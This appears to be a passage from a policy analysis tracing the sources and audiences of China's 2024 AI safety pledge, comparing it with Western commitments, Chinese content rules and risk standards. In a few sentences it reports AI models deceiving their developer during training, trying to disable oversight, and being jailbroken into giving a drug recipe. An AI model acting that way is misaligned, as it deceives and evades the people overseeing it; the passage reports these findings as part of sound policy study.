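This list is slightly weaker evidence because it comes from a document issued four months after the pledge and does not show when each company joined the work. The 2024 technical document is better evidence because it came ten months before the pledge. Nine later signatories helped to draft it, including SenseTime and Zhipu AI, which are not among the ten on the list. At least 12 of the 17 signatories contributed to one document or the other. The exceptions are Tencent, the ByteDance subsidiary, Megvii, Fourth Paradigm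 and the China Telecom subsidiary, all of which could have read the published texts.

The overlap shows that most signatories knew the content rules in detail and that some had a chance to influence them, but not that they used those rules in writing the pledge, or that they wrote the pledge at all. About 40 organisations drafted the national standard, including universities and a research institute of the police ministry, and each may have contributed a lot or a little. CAICT, which runs AIIA's secretariat, is on neither list, so the lists do not show that the pledge's organiser helped draft the rules.

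Colville adds that two scientists who worked on the standard had written a paper on international AI safety with Singer and Sheehan. He takes this as a further sign that the standard reflects how China mainly understands AI safety. It could equally show that the same experts use the term in both senses, applying the content rules in one committee and discussing catastrophic risks in another.

AIIA's own work supports his reading better than the drafting lists do. In April 2024 AIIA and CAICT launched an "AI Safety Benchmark", a set of tests covering ethics, data security and content security. Concordia AI found that AIIA's benchmarks focused mostly on typical content concerns. So eight months before the pledge, the pledge's organisers were using "AI safety" for a project with content security as a main part. But the same benchmark included questions about hazardous chemicals and about whether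 a model showed hostility to humanity, so they did not limit the term to content.

### Frontier research, agents and disclosure

The content rules explain the sixth commitment, on frontier research, less well, though they do touch on the subject. Under the 2024 technical document, providers should watch for long-term risks and be cautious about AI that may be able to deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself. The document also mentions the use of generative AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. A signatory that knew only the domestic rules would still have encountered some of the main concerns of Western safety researchers.

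However, the document sets no requirements for companies on these risks. The passage is in its fourth chapter, while the mandatory assessment covers chapters five to eight, so a company could file a chatbot without reporting on deception or self-replication. None of the 31 risks concerns weapons or loss of control. The draft national standard of May 2024 dropped the passage, as Bit Wise observed, and the final standard did not restore it.

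By the end of 2024, the content rules were moving away from frontier risks while the pledge was starting to cover them, though only through a vague commitment to research "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots. That commitment must have come from another source, but the source could still be Chinese. AIIA and CAICT held workshops on the safety of AI agents in late 2024, according to Concordia AI, and TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework had discussed loss of control that September. The passage in the technical document, however, may be partly foreign in origin. Its drafters included Zhipu AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory, both of which later took part in foreign or foreign-style work on risk thresholds.

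The rules also cover transparency. The technical document requires a chatbot's provider to tell users about the service's limitations, in a place such as the home page or the user agreement, and to summarise the models and algorithms behind it. The pledge's promise to explain what a model can do and where it fails therefore has a domestic counterpart as well as one in Seoul. The rules do not require companies to publish how they manage safety or the results of their research, and the assessment report goes to the regulator. This may be one reason for the low rate of publication. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that researchers in October 2026 found published safety results for only 31 of 857 Chinese model releases.

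The July 2025 revision made the commitments less similar to the content rules. Besides the commitment on international cooperation, it added material on preventing frontier risks, according to the Chinese security news site Secrss (2025). Neither subject appears in the national standard, which regulators had issued three months earlier.

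## The case for parallel invention from shared problems and older standards

AIIA's drafters could have drawn their promises from sources other than the Seoul commitments and the CAC's content rules. Companies that build similar models face similar problems, and companies in China and the West already shared security and risk-management practices for dealing with them. Those two facts could explain the overlap between the texts without any copying.

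Singer and colleagues describe something close to this view, "parallel evolution guided by common technical understanding", but they mean it as a model for future cooperation. In their own history of AI safety in China, ideas from abroad play a large part.

### Similar models and similar failures

Users can often jailbreak a language model, which means getting it to answer requests it would normally refuse. Singer recounts that an early DeepSeek model was easy to jailbreak and reportedly gave one user a recipe for methamphetamine. A developer with that experience doesn't need the Seoul commitments to think of trying to jailbreak its next model before release.

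The argument is weaker for the failures that worry safety researchers most. Singer also cites an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude, expecting its answers to feed into training, deceived the company in 12 per cent of cases. OpenAI's o1 tried to disable its oversight mechanism in 5 per cent of cases. Chinese models may well have had the same tendencies, but Chinese developers would have learned of these results from American publications.

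Still, Chinese concern about severe AI risk predates the Seoul summit. In 2019 Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, led work on a set of principles that included keeping AI 安全 and controllable. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), a group at Peking University, studied artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with human-level ability across most tasks. In *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence*, they traced the danger to three sources: models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and an autonomous consciousness that people might fail to control. They proposed assessing such a system by its ability, motivation and behaviour. The Chinese Academy of Engineering funded the work, according to the article's Chinese edition. The paper appeared more than two years before Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy.

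Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, with Guan and other colleagues, tried to derive limits on AI from a theory of how a catastrophe unfolds. *Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks* divides a catastrophe into three phases: something triggers a failure, the system starts to do harm, and the harm spreads until it threatens humanity. It then considers how to block each phase and arrives at four red lines. An AI must not bypass human oversight, help anyone act against masses of people without their consent, change the operating rules of vital infrastructure without authorisation, or independently research technologies that endanger humanity.

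These rules overlap heavily with the five red lines on self-replication, power seeking, weapons, cyberattacks and deception that Chinese and Western scientists agreed on in Beijing in March 2024. By the paper's own mapping, only the rule on mass action is new. But the paper was written to supply the theory its authors thought the Beijing list lacked, so it did not reach the same conclusions independently. Its latest references date from May 2024, the month of the Seoul summit.

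The volume of this research is easier to measure than its independence. Concordia AI's database of frontier safety papers from Chinese institutions shows about seven a month in 2023 and 18 a month in 2024. Most concerned alignment or robustness, which includes resistance to jailbreaks, and 17 of the 2024 papers had "agent" in the title. Between May and December 2024, the number of key research groups, defined as those with a researcher who had been the anchor author of at least three such papers, rose from 11 to 24.

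The monthly rate held steady through 2024, so the Seoul summit produced no visible jump. Concordia AI places the sharp rise in the two years after ChatGPT's release. ChatGPT was an American product, but it gave researchers in both countries the same concern at the same time, and a common cause like this can produce similar papers without copying.

The connection between the papers and the pledge is looser. Universities accounted for most of the new groups, and only five private company labs met Concordia AI's standard at the end of 2024, so most of the 17 signatories had no such lab. The research helps explain the pledge's commitment on agents and their "uncontrollable elements", but it is less relevant to the promises on data, infrastructure and management.

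### What a corporate security department could have written

Those promises draw on older practices. Armed forces and computer security firms used red teams long before anyone used them to test chatbots. Companies routinely run penetration tests, which target a particular system. In incident response, staff detect a breach, contain it, repair the damage and change whatever allowed it to happen.

Risk management has a common pattern too. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) describes two parts to international standards such as ISO 31000: a management system, which sets out who is responsible and makes top management accountable, and a process for identifying risks, analysing them, deciding which ones matter and treating those. ANSI's *ISO/IEC 23894:2023* describes this newer standard as guidance on AI risks for use with ISO 31000. The AI Risk Management Framework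 from NIST, the American standards agency, divides the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks.

Chinese bodies take the same approach. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* starts from risk management. In the same month as the pledge, CAICT proposed a scheme for companies that begins with system-wide governance and then moves to identifying, assessing and responding to risks, which is close to the ISO sequence.

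Sorting the text of the China AI Industry Alliance pledge along these lines gives the following division.

| Commitment | Ordinary security and risk management | Specific to AI models |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Organisation | A responsible leader, specialised teams, risk assessment over the whole life cycle | Little, apart from safety measures for open-source projects |
| 2. Testing | Tests before each release or update | Red-teaming of models, evaluation of reasoning and decision-making |
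| 3. Data | Encryption, access controls, protection of trade secrets and privacy | Data poisoning, unauthorised model outputs |
| 4. Infrastructure | Monitoring, penetration tests, vulnerability reports, incident response | Nothing |
| 5. Transparency | Disclosure of security measures, warnings in service agreements | A model's capabilities and limitations |
| 6. Research | Publication of findings | Agents, robots, bias, uncontrollable elements |

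A bank or a power company could have made most of the first, third and fourth commitments. Even the promise to "define realistic safety risk baselines", the closest the pledge comes to a Seoul threshold, has an older counterpart in "risk criteria", the ISO term for what an organisation judges a risk against. Ziosi and colleagues treat the capability thresholds in Western frameworks as a way of putting such criteria into practice. A drafter who knew only the general risk-management standards would have had reason to promise a baseline, but not to tie it to a dangerous capability.

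The pledge's omissions fit this account. Ziosi and colleagues compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with the international standards. The companies had added capability thresholds and a set of frontier risks chosen in advance, and some had added outside testing, which the standards rarely include. The pledge has no thresholds, no list of catastrophic risks to test for and no promise of outside assessment. It contains much of what the Western frameworks took from older practice but little of what they added. However, a drafter who worked from the Seoul text and cut the demanding parts would have produced the same pattern, so the omissions don't settle whether the pledge derives from that text.

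The standards also cannot explain everything in the pledge. Ziosi and colleagues point out that standards bodies designed them before general-purpose AI. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, says that conventional risk management may be inadequate for some risks. So a drafter working only from the standards would have had little guidance on agents or on testing a large model's reasoning.

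By 2026 Chinese and Western writers were openly using the same standards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of Concordia AI and Zhipu AI, quotes the international standard IEC/ISO 31010 on identifying risks and cites both TC260 and international scientific reports. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), to which Concordia AI contributed alongside researchers from Oxford, MIT and Stanford, takes its overall structure from ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894. Both texts came out more than a year after the pledge, so they are only indirect evidence of what AIIA's drafters consulted in 2024.

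### Weighing generic and distinctive matches

An odd phrase or arbitrary detail shared by two safety pledges is better evidence of copying than a shared sensible promise. Scholars use the same reasoning to work out which manuscript a medieval scribe copied. They look for mistakes that two manuscripts share and pay little attention to passages that both get right, because two scribes seldom make the same odd slip by chance.

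Red-teaming is a weak match by this rule. It comes first in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists it among the methods common to many developers' frameworks, so its presence in a Chinese text is weak evidence of which document the drafters had read. A shared order of topics is strong evidence only if the order is arbitrary. Two texts that both go from identifying risks to reducing them may just be following the usual risk-management process.

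A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the difference matters. Suppose a reader starts with even odds that the drafters worked from the Seoul text or that they used only general security practice and standards. For each piece of evidence, the reader estimates its probability under each explanation, divides the first probability by the second to get a likelihood ratio, and multiplies the odds of borrowing by that ratio.

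| Evidence | Probability if the drafters used Seoul | Probability if they did not | Likelihood ratio | Running probability of borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both texts promise tests before release | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 51% |
| The Chinese text has no risk thresholds | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 31% |
| Both texts contain the same odd phrase | 0.30 | 0.01 | 30 | 93% |

The promise to test hardly changes the estimate of whether the commitments derive from Western frameworks. More matches of this kind add less evidence than their number suggests because they tend to occur together. A drafter who consults a security manual, for example, will find encryption, access controls and incident response in it. A single unusual shared phrase outweighs both the promise to test and the missing thresholds.

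The last row is also the most fragile, because a translator who knew the Seoul text could have supplied the unusual phrase. If that possibility raises the probability of a match without borrowing by the drafters from 0.01 to 0.15, the ratio drops to 2 and the final figure to 47 per cent. Singer's observation that the language is "sometimes identical" is therefore strong evidence that the drafters borrowed only if the identical words are unusual and also appear in the Chinese text.

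### Researchers who read each other

The main objection to parallel invention is that Chinese and Western researchers were reading each other's work and meeting throughout. An early Chinese think tank white paper, translated in DigiChina's *Key Chinese Think Tank’s “AI Security White Paper” (Excerpts)*, traces concern about AI from Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics to the 2017 Asilomar Principles.

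The Chinese research described above also draws on both Chinese and Western sources. Liu and colleagues cite a 2015 Chinese newspaper article and a 2018 exchange between Chinese computer scientists. They also cite Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper whose first author, Dario Amodei, later co-founded Anthropic. Zeng and colleagues cite the same two Western works and the NIST framework, and they mention the White House commitments. From 2023, prominent Chinese scientists also signed joint statements on AI risk with Western scientists.

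In the foreword to its December 2024 risk report, CAICT says that it drew widely on international initiatives, the efforts of other economies and industry practice, so it did not claim to have worked independently.

All this makes full independence implausible, but it does not show that the Seoul commitments were the source. Chinese researchers did much of their reading of Western work before any company frameworks existed to copy, and a Chinese drafter and a British one could both have taken the idea of losing control of AI from Bostrom. Western influence is hardly an objection to parallel invention in encryption, penetration tests or incident response, which neither side learned from AI safety researchers. It matters most for the sixth commitment, because Chinese work on severe risk had drawn on Western literature for years.

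Shared problems and older standards also don't explain why companies published their commitments. They give a company reasons to encrypt its data and test its models, but it could do both without joining 16 other firms in a public pledge with an English version.

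## The case that the documents address foreign audiences

The organisers published the commitments, in English as well as Chinese, partly because they wanted people abroad to read them. Economists and political scientists have a useful theory for the separate question of how much foreign readers should believe the commitments.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence imagined an employer who cannot tell able workers from less able ones. A less able worker is worth 1 to the employer and an able one is worth 2. Education makes neither more productive, but y units of it cost a less able worker y and an able worker only y/2.

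Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* of education and 1 to everyone else. The less able worker won't get the education if 2 − y* is less than 1, which means y* is above 1. The able worker will get it if 2 − y*/2 is more than 1, which means y* is below 2. With any requirement between 1 and 2, the employer can therefore infer ability from education, because the signal costs the two workers different amounts. If it cost them the same, both would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing.

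Cheap talk is a message that carries no direct penalty for the sender, whether or not it is true. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that a listener can still learn something from it if the two sides' interests are close enough. The further apart their interests are, the vaguer the message becomes.

The political scientist James Fearon applied the idea of costly signals to governments in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997). Leaders tie their hands when they do something that will hurt them only if they back down, such as making a vow in front of voters. They sink costs when they accept a loss at the outset, whatever they do later, for instance by mobilising troops. A safety pledge could involve either kind of signal.

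| | When the company pays | Example in a safety pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk | Never | A general promise to test models, which outsiders cannot check |
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its word | A published threshold for halting development, which customers or regulators could hold against it |
| Sinking costs | At once, whatever happens later | Paying outside testers, or delaying a finished model while they work |

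The December 2024 pledge gives foreign readers little evidence of the companies' intentions, because a careless company can appoint a head of safety and promise red-teaming almost as easily as a careful one. Publicly naming the companies puts some pressure on them to comply, since each has a reputation to lose, but the promises are so general that a foreigner would struggle to prove a breach. The companies may still be sincere. Chinese developers and foreign governments both want to avoid a disaster, which gives the companies some reason to be honest even without enforcement, although the two sides also compete.

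### Differences between the Chinese and the English

The clearest textual evidence of a foreign audience is one sentence in the July 2025 revision, which Secrss (2025) carries in both Chinese and English. Self-discipline is a key to winning 社会信任 (the trust of society) in the Chinese version, but a foundation for gaining "the trust of the international community" in the English. The seventh commitment differs similarly. In the Chinese version, the companies promise to help close the "intelligence divide", in a passage about popular science and skills training that could easily refer to people within China. The English version changes this to the "global intelligence divide".

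The English version of the first pledge, from December 2024, already addressed a foreign audience, with the China AI Industry Alliance signatories hoping to earn "the trust of the global community". The July 2025 revision reworded that sentence but kept the foreign audience, while its Chinese version refers to 社会信任 ("society's trust"). The December 2024 Chinese version probably used the same phrase, because the two English preambles match almost sentence for sentence, but the mismatch between the Chinese and English is certain only for July 2025.

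A translator's habits could explain part of the difference. The standard Chinese term for "international community" is 国际社会, literally "international society", so a translator used to diplomatic documents might have added "international" without being told to. The added "global" makes an accident somewhat less likely. The drafters probably described the same promise in terms they thought each audience would like. An intent to deceive either audience seems unlikely, because CAICT published the two versions together, paragraph by paragraph, where any bilingual reader could compare them.

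The English and Chinese versions of CnAISDA's own documents differ in more important ways. Singer and colleagues point out that "safety" comes before "development" in its English name and after it in the Chinese. They suggest that this may emphasise safety abroad while keeping development first at home. They also reproduce, in both languages, the proposals CnAISDA presented in Paris. The English version calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, while the Chinese version calls for early warning (预警) about such systems without mentioning thresholds.

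A threshold is a firmer idea than a warning, and foreign readers knew the term from the Seoul summit. The Chinese text mentions catastrophic risk and red lines, so the drafters were not hiding those concerns from domestic readers. But the evidence for CnAISDA's apparent support for thresholds, which seemed to show that Chinese institutions accepted the idea, comes only from the English version.

Two phrases in the revision's preamble, on AI's profound influence on human civilisation and on its unpredictable risks, also come almost word for word from Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, a diplomatic text addressed to other countries. This is weak evidence of a foreign audience, since Chinese officials would also recognise and approve of them.

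### The launches in Paris and Shanghai

The choice of venue suggests a foreign audience, and translation cannot account for it. CnAISDA made its debut in February 2025 at a side event in Paris titled "Promoting International Cooperation on AI Safety and Inclusive Development". Its best-known advocate, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, introduced it there and in an English-language newspaper. She also heads Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, which had been following foreign AI safety institutes closely. In November 2024, a month before the companies' pledge, the centre published a briefing on the first meeting of the institutes' international network, which it expected to lead global AI governance in a new direction.

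In June 2025, Singer and colleagues reported that CnAISDA's website appeared to exist only in English and that the association seemed to have no staff or budget of its own. Their later article for AI Frontiers again noted that it lacked a Chinese-language site. Many observers had expected the Third Plenum's call for AI safety oversight to produce a body that tested models. Singer and colleagues wrote that China had instead created "more of an engagement platform than a supervision system".

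The Paris launch is good evidence about CnAISDA, but CnAISDA did not exist publicly when the companies signed AIIA's pledge in December 2024. The launch therefore helps explain the July 2025 revision, which CnAISDA's members issued, better than it explains the original pledge.

The revision had a partly foreign audience from its first day. CAICT's president presented it at a session hosted by CnAISDA at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The audience included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and David Patterson from abroad, and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. In its notice, CAICT said the new material on international cooperation and frontier risks showed Chinese industry's firm resolve and openness to working with the rest of the world. CAICT thus came close to admitting that the additions were meant as a signal, because it was describing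 what they would show about the companies.

CAICT added that foreign colleagues at the conference had highly praised China's progress with voluntary safety commitments. It named none of them, and attending a session does not mean endorsing a document. The remark also appeared in a Chinese-language notice for Chinese readers, so CAICT was using foreign approval to impress people at home. The technology site IThome ran most of the notice on 30 July without the remark. The live audience also included Chinese officials, among them a vice-mayor of Shanghai and the head of a centre under the state planning agency, who both gave speeches.

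The new commitment on cooperation asks little of companies, only that they join global discussions and share good practice. The subject was also familiar to AIIA. New America's *Translation* (2019) lists international engagement among the themes of a draft pledge that AIIA had published that May. Drafters writing mainly for foreigners would therefore have had good reason to include such a commitment in December 2024, and its omission is evidence against a mainly foreign audience for the first pledge.

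Two days after the Shanghai launch, CAICT announced an initiative on the safety of open-source models with the United Nations Industrial Development Organization, the British Standards Institution and Ant Group, which had signed the pledge. City News Service's *Open-source safety initiatives unveiled as AI agents enter everyday business* (2025) lists its four principles: safety standards, secure infrastructure, responsible use and inclusive international collaboration. These principles are as general as the pledge, but CAICT had to persuade two outside bodies to join, which takes more effort than having a document translated.

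The best evidence that the organisers of the first pledge had foreigners in mind comes from CAICT's risk report of December 2024. It argues that industry must play a larger part in international governance because AI products cross borders and a flaw in an open-source model can quickly affect many countries. It recommends joint testing with foreign organisations and semi-official dialogues. However, CAICT's two other reasons for industry to act apply equally at home. Companies can respond to new problems faster than lawmakers can, and they are well placed to coordinate the many firms involved in a single AI product.

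### The Seoul commitments as the more direct signal

Chinese companies that mainly wanted to reassure foreign governments had a better option in the Seoul commitments, which the UK and Republic of Korea governments had already published. Signing would have committed them to setting thresholds. Chinese companies knew about this option because, according to Singer, the organisers had approached some of them before the summit. The start-up Zhipu AI signed in Seoul, and two others, 01.AI and MiniMax, signed on the sidelines of the Paris summit. Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent, which have large international businesses and arguably more to gain from foreign trust, signed only the Chinese pledge.

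CAICT also knew about the more demanding option. Its December 2024 risk report describes what the companies promised in Seoul, including the thresholds and the pauses. CAICT's survey of AI development from the same month leaves these promises out, but given the risk report, that omission is weak evidence that the CAICT staff who organised the less demanding pledge had overlooked Seoul.

This is strong evidence against a signal to foreigners that required a substantial commitment, but it is compatible with one that required little. A company that wanted some international goodwill without publishing a safety framework would have preferred the Chinese pledge and its English translation.

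### Regulators, customers and investors in China

CAICT has followed up the pledge mainly with Chinese companies. It asked signatories for details of their safety work in early 2025, and in its July notice it promised to work with them on disclosure and testing. In its January 2026 report on AI safety governance, CAICT discusses the pledge under industry practice, not in the section on international cooperation. It presents the pledge as a way to build a trustworthy industry, and hopes that tests of companies' claims will give people more confidence in large models.

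The same report has chapters on finance, healthcare, transport, energy and telecommunications, whose companies and institutions are potential buyers of Chinese models. The pledge suits these readers because its commitment on testing names healthcare and finance, among other fields. That commitment is more useful to a Chinese hospital choosing a chatbot than to a foreign official worried about bioweapons.

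Regulators are another likely audience. A company that signs shows the industry ministry that it is cooperative, and may hope for lighter rules in return. The risk report encourages this hope by presenting industry standards and tools as a flexible complement to government regulation. Investors might also be reassured that a company is on good terms with the ministry, but there is less evidence that the organisers were thinking of them.

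Foreign readers may find the pledge more believable because Chinese regulators read it too. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (1989), by Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons, showed that a speaker can sometimes be more credible in public than in private, because a lie that would help with one listener would hurt with the other. A company that exaggerates its safety work to impress foreigners risks embarrassing itself before the ministry whose think tank keeps the list of signatories. This gives foreign readers more reason to believe the pledge only on matters that the ministry checks or cares about, and the pledge contains little on catastrophic risk that the ministry could check.

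### Which foreign audience

Western governments and their safety institutes are the obvious audience for CnAISDA, given its English name and its launch at a summit in Paris. But the United States, the most important of those governments, was losing interest. Vice President JD Vance said at the summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and in June 2025 the United States dropped "safety" from its institute's name. Other governments were more receptive. Singer and colleagues note that Britain's institute had contacted Chinese organisations and that Singapore had worked with a Beijing laboratory on red-teaming.

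By July 2025, the evidence pointed more towards developing countries as the intended audience. The revision's English text included a promise to help close a global divide, and two days later CAICT partnered with UNIDO, which promotes industry in poorer countries. At the same Shanghai conference, Premier Li Qiang backed a new World AI Cooperation Organization. These moves fit Xi's 2023 initiative, under which every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its size, strength or social system. In its risk report, CAICT had also urged China to take part in and lead international governance through the United Nations, the G20, the BRICS group of emerging economies and the Belt and Road programme. However, the December 2024 pledge has no commitment aimed at developing countries.

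Customers abroad are a third possible audience. The pledge covers trade secrets, users' uploaded data and the safety of open-source models, all of which matter to a foreign company considering building on a Chinese model. In a newspaper article, Fu Ying answered Bengio's warnings about open models by arguing that openness makes problems easier to find, which shows that foreign opinion of these models mattered to at least one influential person. But Chinese customers want secure data and reliable models too, so these promises do not show that the drafters were thinking of exports.

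### Beijing's response to a proposed slowdown

In a proposal on AI safety, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a "worldwide pacing of the frontier", which he said would require cooperation with China. According to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026), he also wanted democracies to keep as large a lead as possible over autocracies and supported export controls on advanced chips. On 14 September 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman responded by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

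The third version of TC260's governance framework appeared on the same day. It covers autonomous agents, cyber threats from frontier models and the possibility of AI improving itself. The researcher Gabriel Wagner saw more common ground with Amodei in it than people might assume. The framework is very unlikely to have been a reply to Amodei, since such a document takes more than a few days to prepare. But Beijing rejected an American plan while issuing its own guidance on some of the same dangers. Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, concludes that Beijing wants an equal say in setting AI standards.

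A similar wish could explain why so many companies signed the Chinese pledge in December 2024 after so few had signed in Seoul. Joining the Seoul commitments would have meant accepting rules that Britain and South Korea had organised, whereas a Chinese pledge with an English version let the companies appear as rule-makers. The comparison is limited because the 2026 evidence concerns a government's response to a rival's proposal, while the companies were making voluntary promises almost two years earlier. Still, it shows that companies could have wanted foreign recognition without signing in Seoul, provided that they and their ministry wanted to be recognised as rule-makers.

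## Whose wording the pledge uses, clause by clause

In the January 2026 report on AI safety governance, CAICT says it researched, drafted and released the pledge through AIIA. CAICT's December 2024 risk report is therefore a good guide to the drafters' vocabulary.

In that report, CAICT summarised both the Seoul commitments and the American companies' promises to the White House to test models rigorously before release and to share their experience of managing risk. So CAICT, which drafted the pledge, knew both texts, at least in outline.

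The title of the Chinese pledge is a small clue that points to Seoul more than to the White House. CAICT's Chinese name for the Seoul commitments is 前沿人工智能安全承诺, which is the pledge's title preceded by 前沿 ("frontier"). CAICT called the American promises 自愿承诺书 (voluntary letters of commitment). The drafters could have arrived at the title on their own, since 承诺 (commitment) is a common word in Chinese paperwork.

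Dropping "frontier" also fits a difference in scope. The Seoul promises apply only to frontier models, and the White House promises only to models more powerful than the best a company has already produced, while the China AI Industry Alliance signatories made promises about AI models in general.

In the table below, a match is generic if any competent drafter might have written the clause, and distinctive if the match is hard to explain without a shared source. The Chinese phrases discussed after the table come from the July 2025 revision. Its first five commitments are almost the same in English as those of December 2024, but the sixth changed more, so its Chinese is a less certain guide to the December 2024 wording.

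| December 2024 pledge | Closest Western clause | Closest Chinese rule or official text | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A safety team, a named leader, risk management over the life cycle | Seoul: assign roles and responsibilities, assess risks across the life cycle | CAICT's risk report: a dedicated team under a senior leader, covering the life cycle | Generic match |
| 2. Red-teaming before release or update, tests in five sectors | Both: internal and external red-teaming | Generative AI rules: assessment before launch and after important updates | Generic match on testing, no match on sectors |
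| 3. Security of training data and operational data | White House: research on protecting privacy | Generative AI rules on training data and users' inputs | No match |
| 4. Infrastructure security | Both: cybersecurity for unreleased model weights, outside reports of vulnerabilities | Generative AI rules: vulnerability audits and backups | Generic match on security, no match on weights |
| 5. Disclosure of capabilities, applicable fields and limitations | Both: public reports on capabilities, limitations and domains of use | Generative AI rules: disclosure of intended uses and limitations | Generic match, though close in wording |
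| 6a. Research on agents, robots and bias | White House: research on societal risks, including bias and discrimination | CAICT's risk report: progress in agents and robots is outpacing governance | Generic match |
| 6b. AI systems that help with society's challenges | White House: frontier systems to help with society's greatest challenges | Global AI Governance Initiative: AI to tackle global challenges such as climate change | Distinctive match |

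### The White House list inside the Seoul text

The UK and Republic of Korea governments published the Seoul commitments in 2024. The numbered paragraphs on thresholds were new, but the separate list of eight best practices repeats the eight White House commitments of 2023 in the same order, with only small changes in wording.

| White House commitment | Change in the Seoul list | December 2024 pledge |
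|---|---|---|
| 1. Internal and external red-teaming for misuse, societal risks and national security | The aim is now "severe and novel threats" | Red-teaming, with no outside testers or named threats |
| 2. Information sharing among companies and governments | Shortened to "information sharing" | Absent, apart from publishing research |
| 3. Cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards for unreleased model weights | None | General infrastructure security |
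| 4. Incentives for outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities | None | Companies look for their own vulnerabilities |
| 5. Ways for users to recognise AI-generated sound and images | No mention of watermarking | Absent |
| 6. Public reports on capabilities, limitations and suitable uses | No mention of fairness and bias | Present |
| 7. Research on societal risks, including bias, discrimination and privacy | No examples | Present, with bias and discrimination |
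| 8. Frontier systems to help with society's greatest challenges | "Society's" becomes "the world's" | Present, with "society" |

Four of the eight practices have a clear counterpart in the pledge and two have a partial one. Of the similarities that Singer lists, only the promise to build internal structures for safety comes from the part written for Seoul. Red-teaming, transparency, research and using AI for global problems all come from the older list, which began in Washington.

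The promise of internal structures is also weak evidence that the pledge drew on Seoul. Seoul signatories agree to assign "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources", but the text doesn't mention a team or a leader. CAICT's risk report is closer to the pledge. It tells companies to form a dedicated risk team under a senior leader and to cover the whole life cycle of an AI system.

Apart from its commitments on management and data, the pledge covers testing, security, transparency, research and society's challenges in the same order as the White House and Seoul lists. If every order were equally likely, the chance of five topics matching this way would be 1 in 120.

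The real chance is much higher than that, because an author might naturally start with testing and end on a hopeful note, and the order of the White House list follows a simple scheme. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the first version of the commitments, names safety, security and trust as its three principles. CAICT also had its own division of technical risks into data, models, software and infrastructure, which could have produced the middle of the pledge. But CAICT put data first, while the pledge puts models first, as the Western lists do. The sequence moderately supports the idea that the drafters had the list in front of them, though it can't show which copy they had.

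### The closest matches

The final promise of the December 2024 pledge, to develop and deploy AI systems that help with the challenges facing society, is the one most likely to have been borrowed. It appears in all three texts, each time at the end of the list. It is not a safety measure, so a drafter working from a security manual or the content rules would have had little reason to add it.

The Chinese wording supports the match, since 开发和部署 (develop and deploy), 帮助应对 (help address) and 社会面临的挑战 (challenges facing society) together come close to a translation of the White House clause. In the December 2024 English version, these challenges are "the most pressing". In the July 2025 English version they are only "pressing", and the Chinese version published with it has no equivalent adjective.

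The drafters probably took the structure of this clause from the Western list and added a Chinese slogan, 智能向善 ("AI for good"), from Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative. The initiative could also be the source of the rest of the clause, since its Chinese text supports using AI for sustainable development and for global challenges such as climate change and biodiversity loss. But it refers to global challenges, as the Seoul text does, while the pledge refers to society's challenges.

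Two details suggest that the pledge drew on the White House version of the list rather than Seoul's copy. The pledge uses the word "society", and it mentions bias and discrimination, which the White House text gives as examples of societal risks and the Seoul text omits. Neither detail is strong evidence, because 社会 (society) is among the most common words in Chinese official prose and discrimination is a category in China's domestic content rules. The pledge's title suggests Seoul instead. A drafter who had read both texts could easily have produced this mixture.

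The commitment on transparency looks like an even better match in English. Companies promise information about a model's "capabilities, applicable fields, and limitations", and both Western texts list capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use. The resemblance is weaker in Chinese, where the first item is 功能 (functions). The drafters used the usual word for capabilities, 能力, in the commitment on testing. A product's capabilities include the functions its maker offers and also things nobody intended, such as helping with a weapon.

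The pledge also has no counterpart to "inappropriate use". The rest is close to an ordinary product description, and Chinese rules already required companies to disclose a service's intended uses and limitations. The three items together may still borrow from the Western list, but a drafter could have assembled them without it.

The White House and CAICT both use the term "red-teaming", but they mean partly different work. The White House asks red teams to give special attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, control of physical systems, self-replication and bias. In CAICT's risk report, a red team imitates a real attacker by searching source code and third-party software for flaws and back doors, and by feeding the model hostile inputs. A "blue team" then practises the defence. A company could do everything CAICT describes without finding out whether its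 model helps novices make a pathogen.

The research commitment mentions agents, robots, bias and "uncontrollable elements" in one sentence. The White House list of red-teaming subjects has a similar mixture, but CAICT's report is a closer source. It names agents and robots together as fields where innovation is moving faster than governance. It also divides AI's dangers into those that arise inside a system, such as loss of control, and those that arise from its use, such as discrimination. The pledge's sentence reads like a condensed version of these points.

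### Differences between the published English and the Chinese

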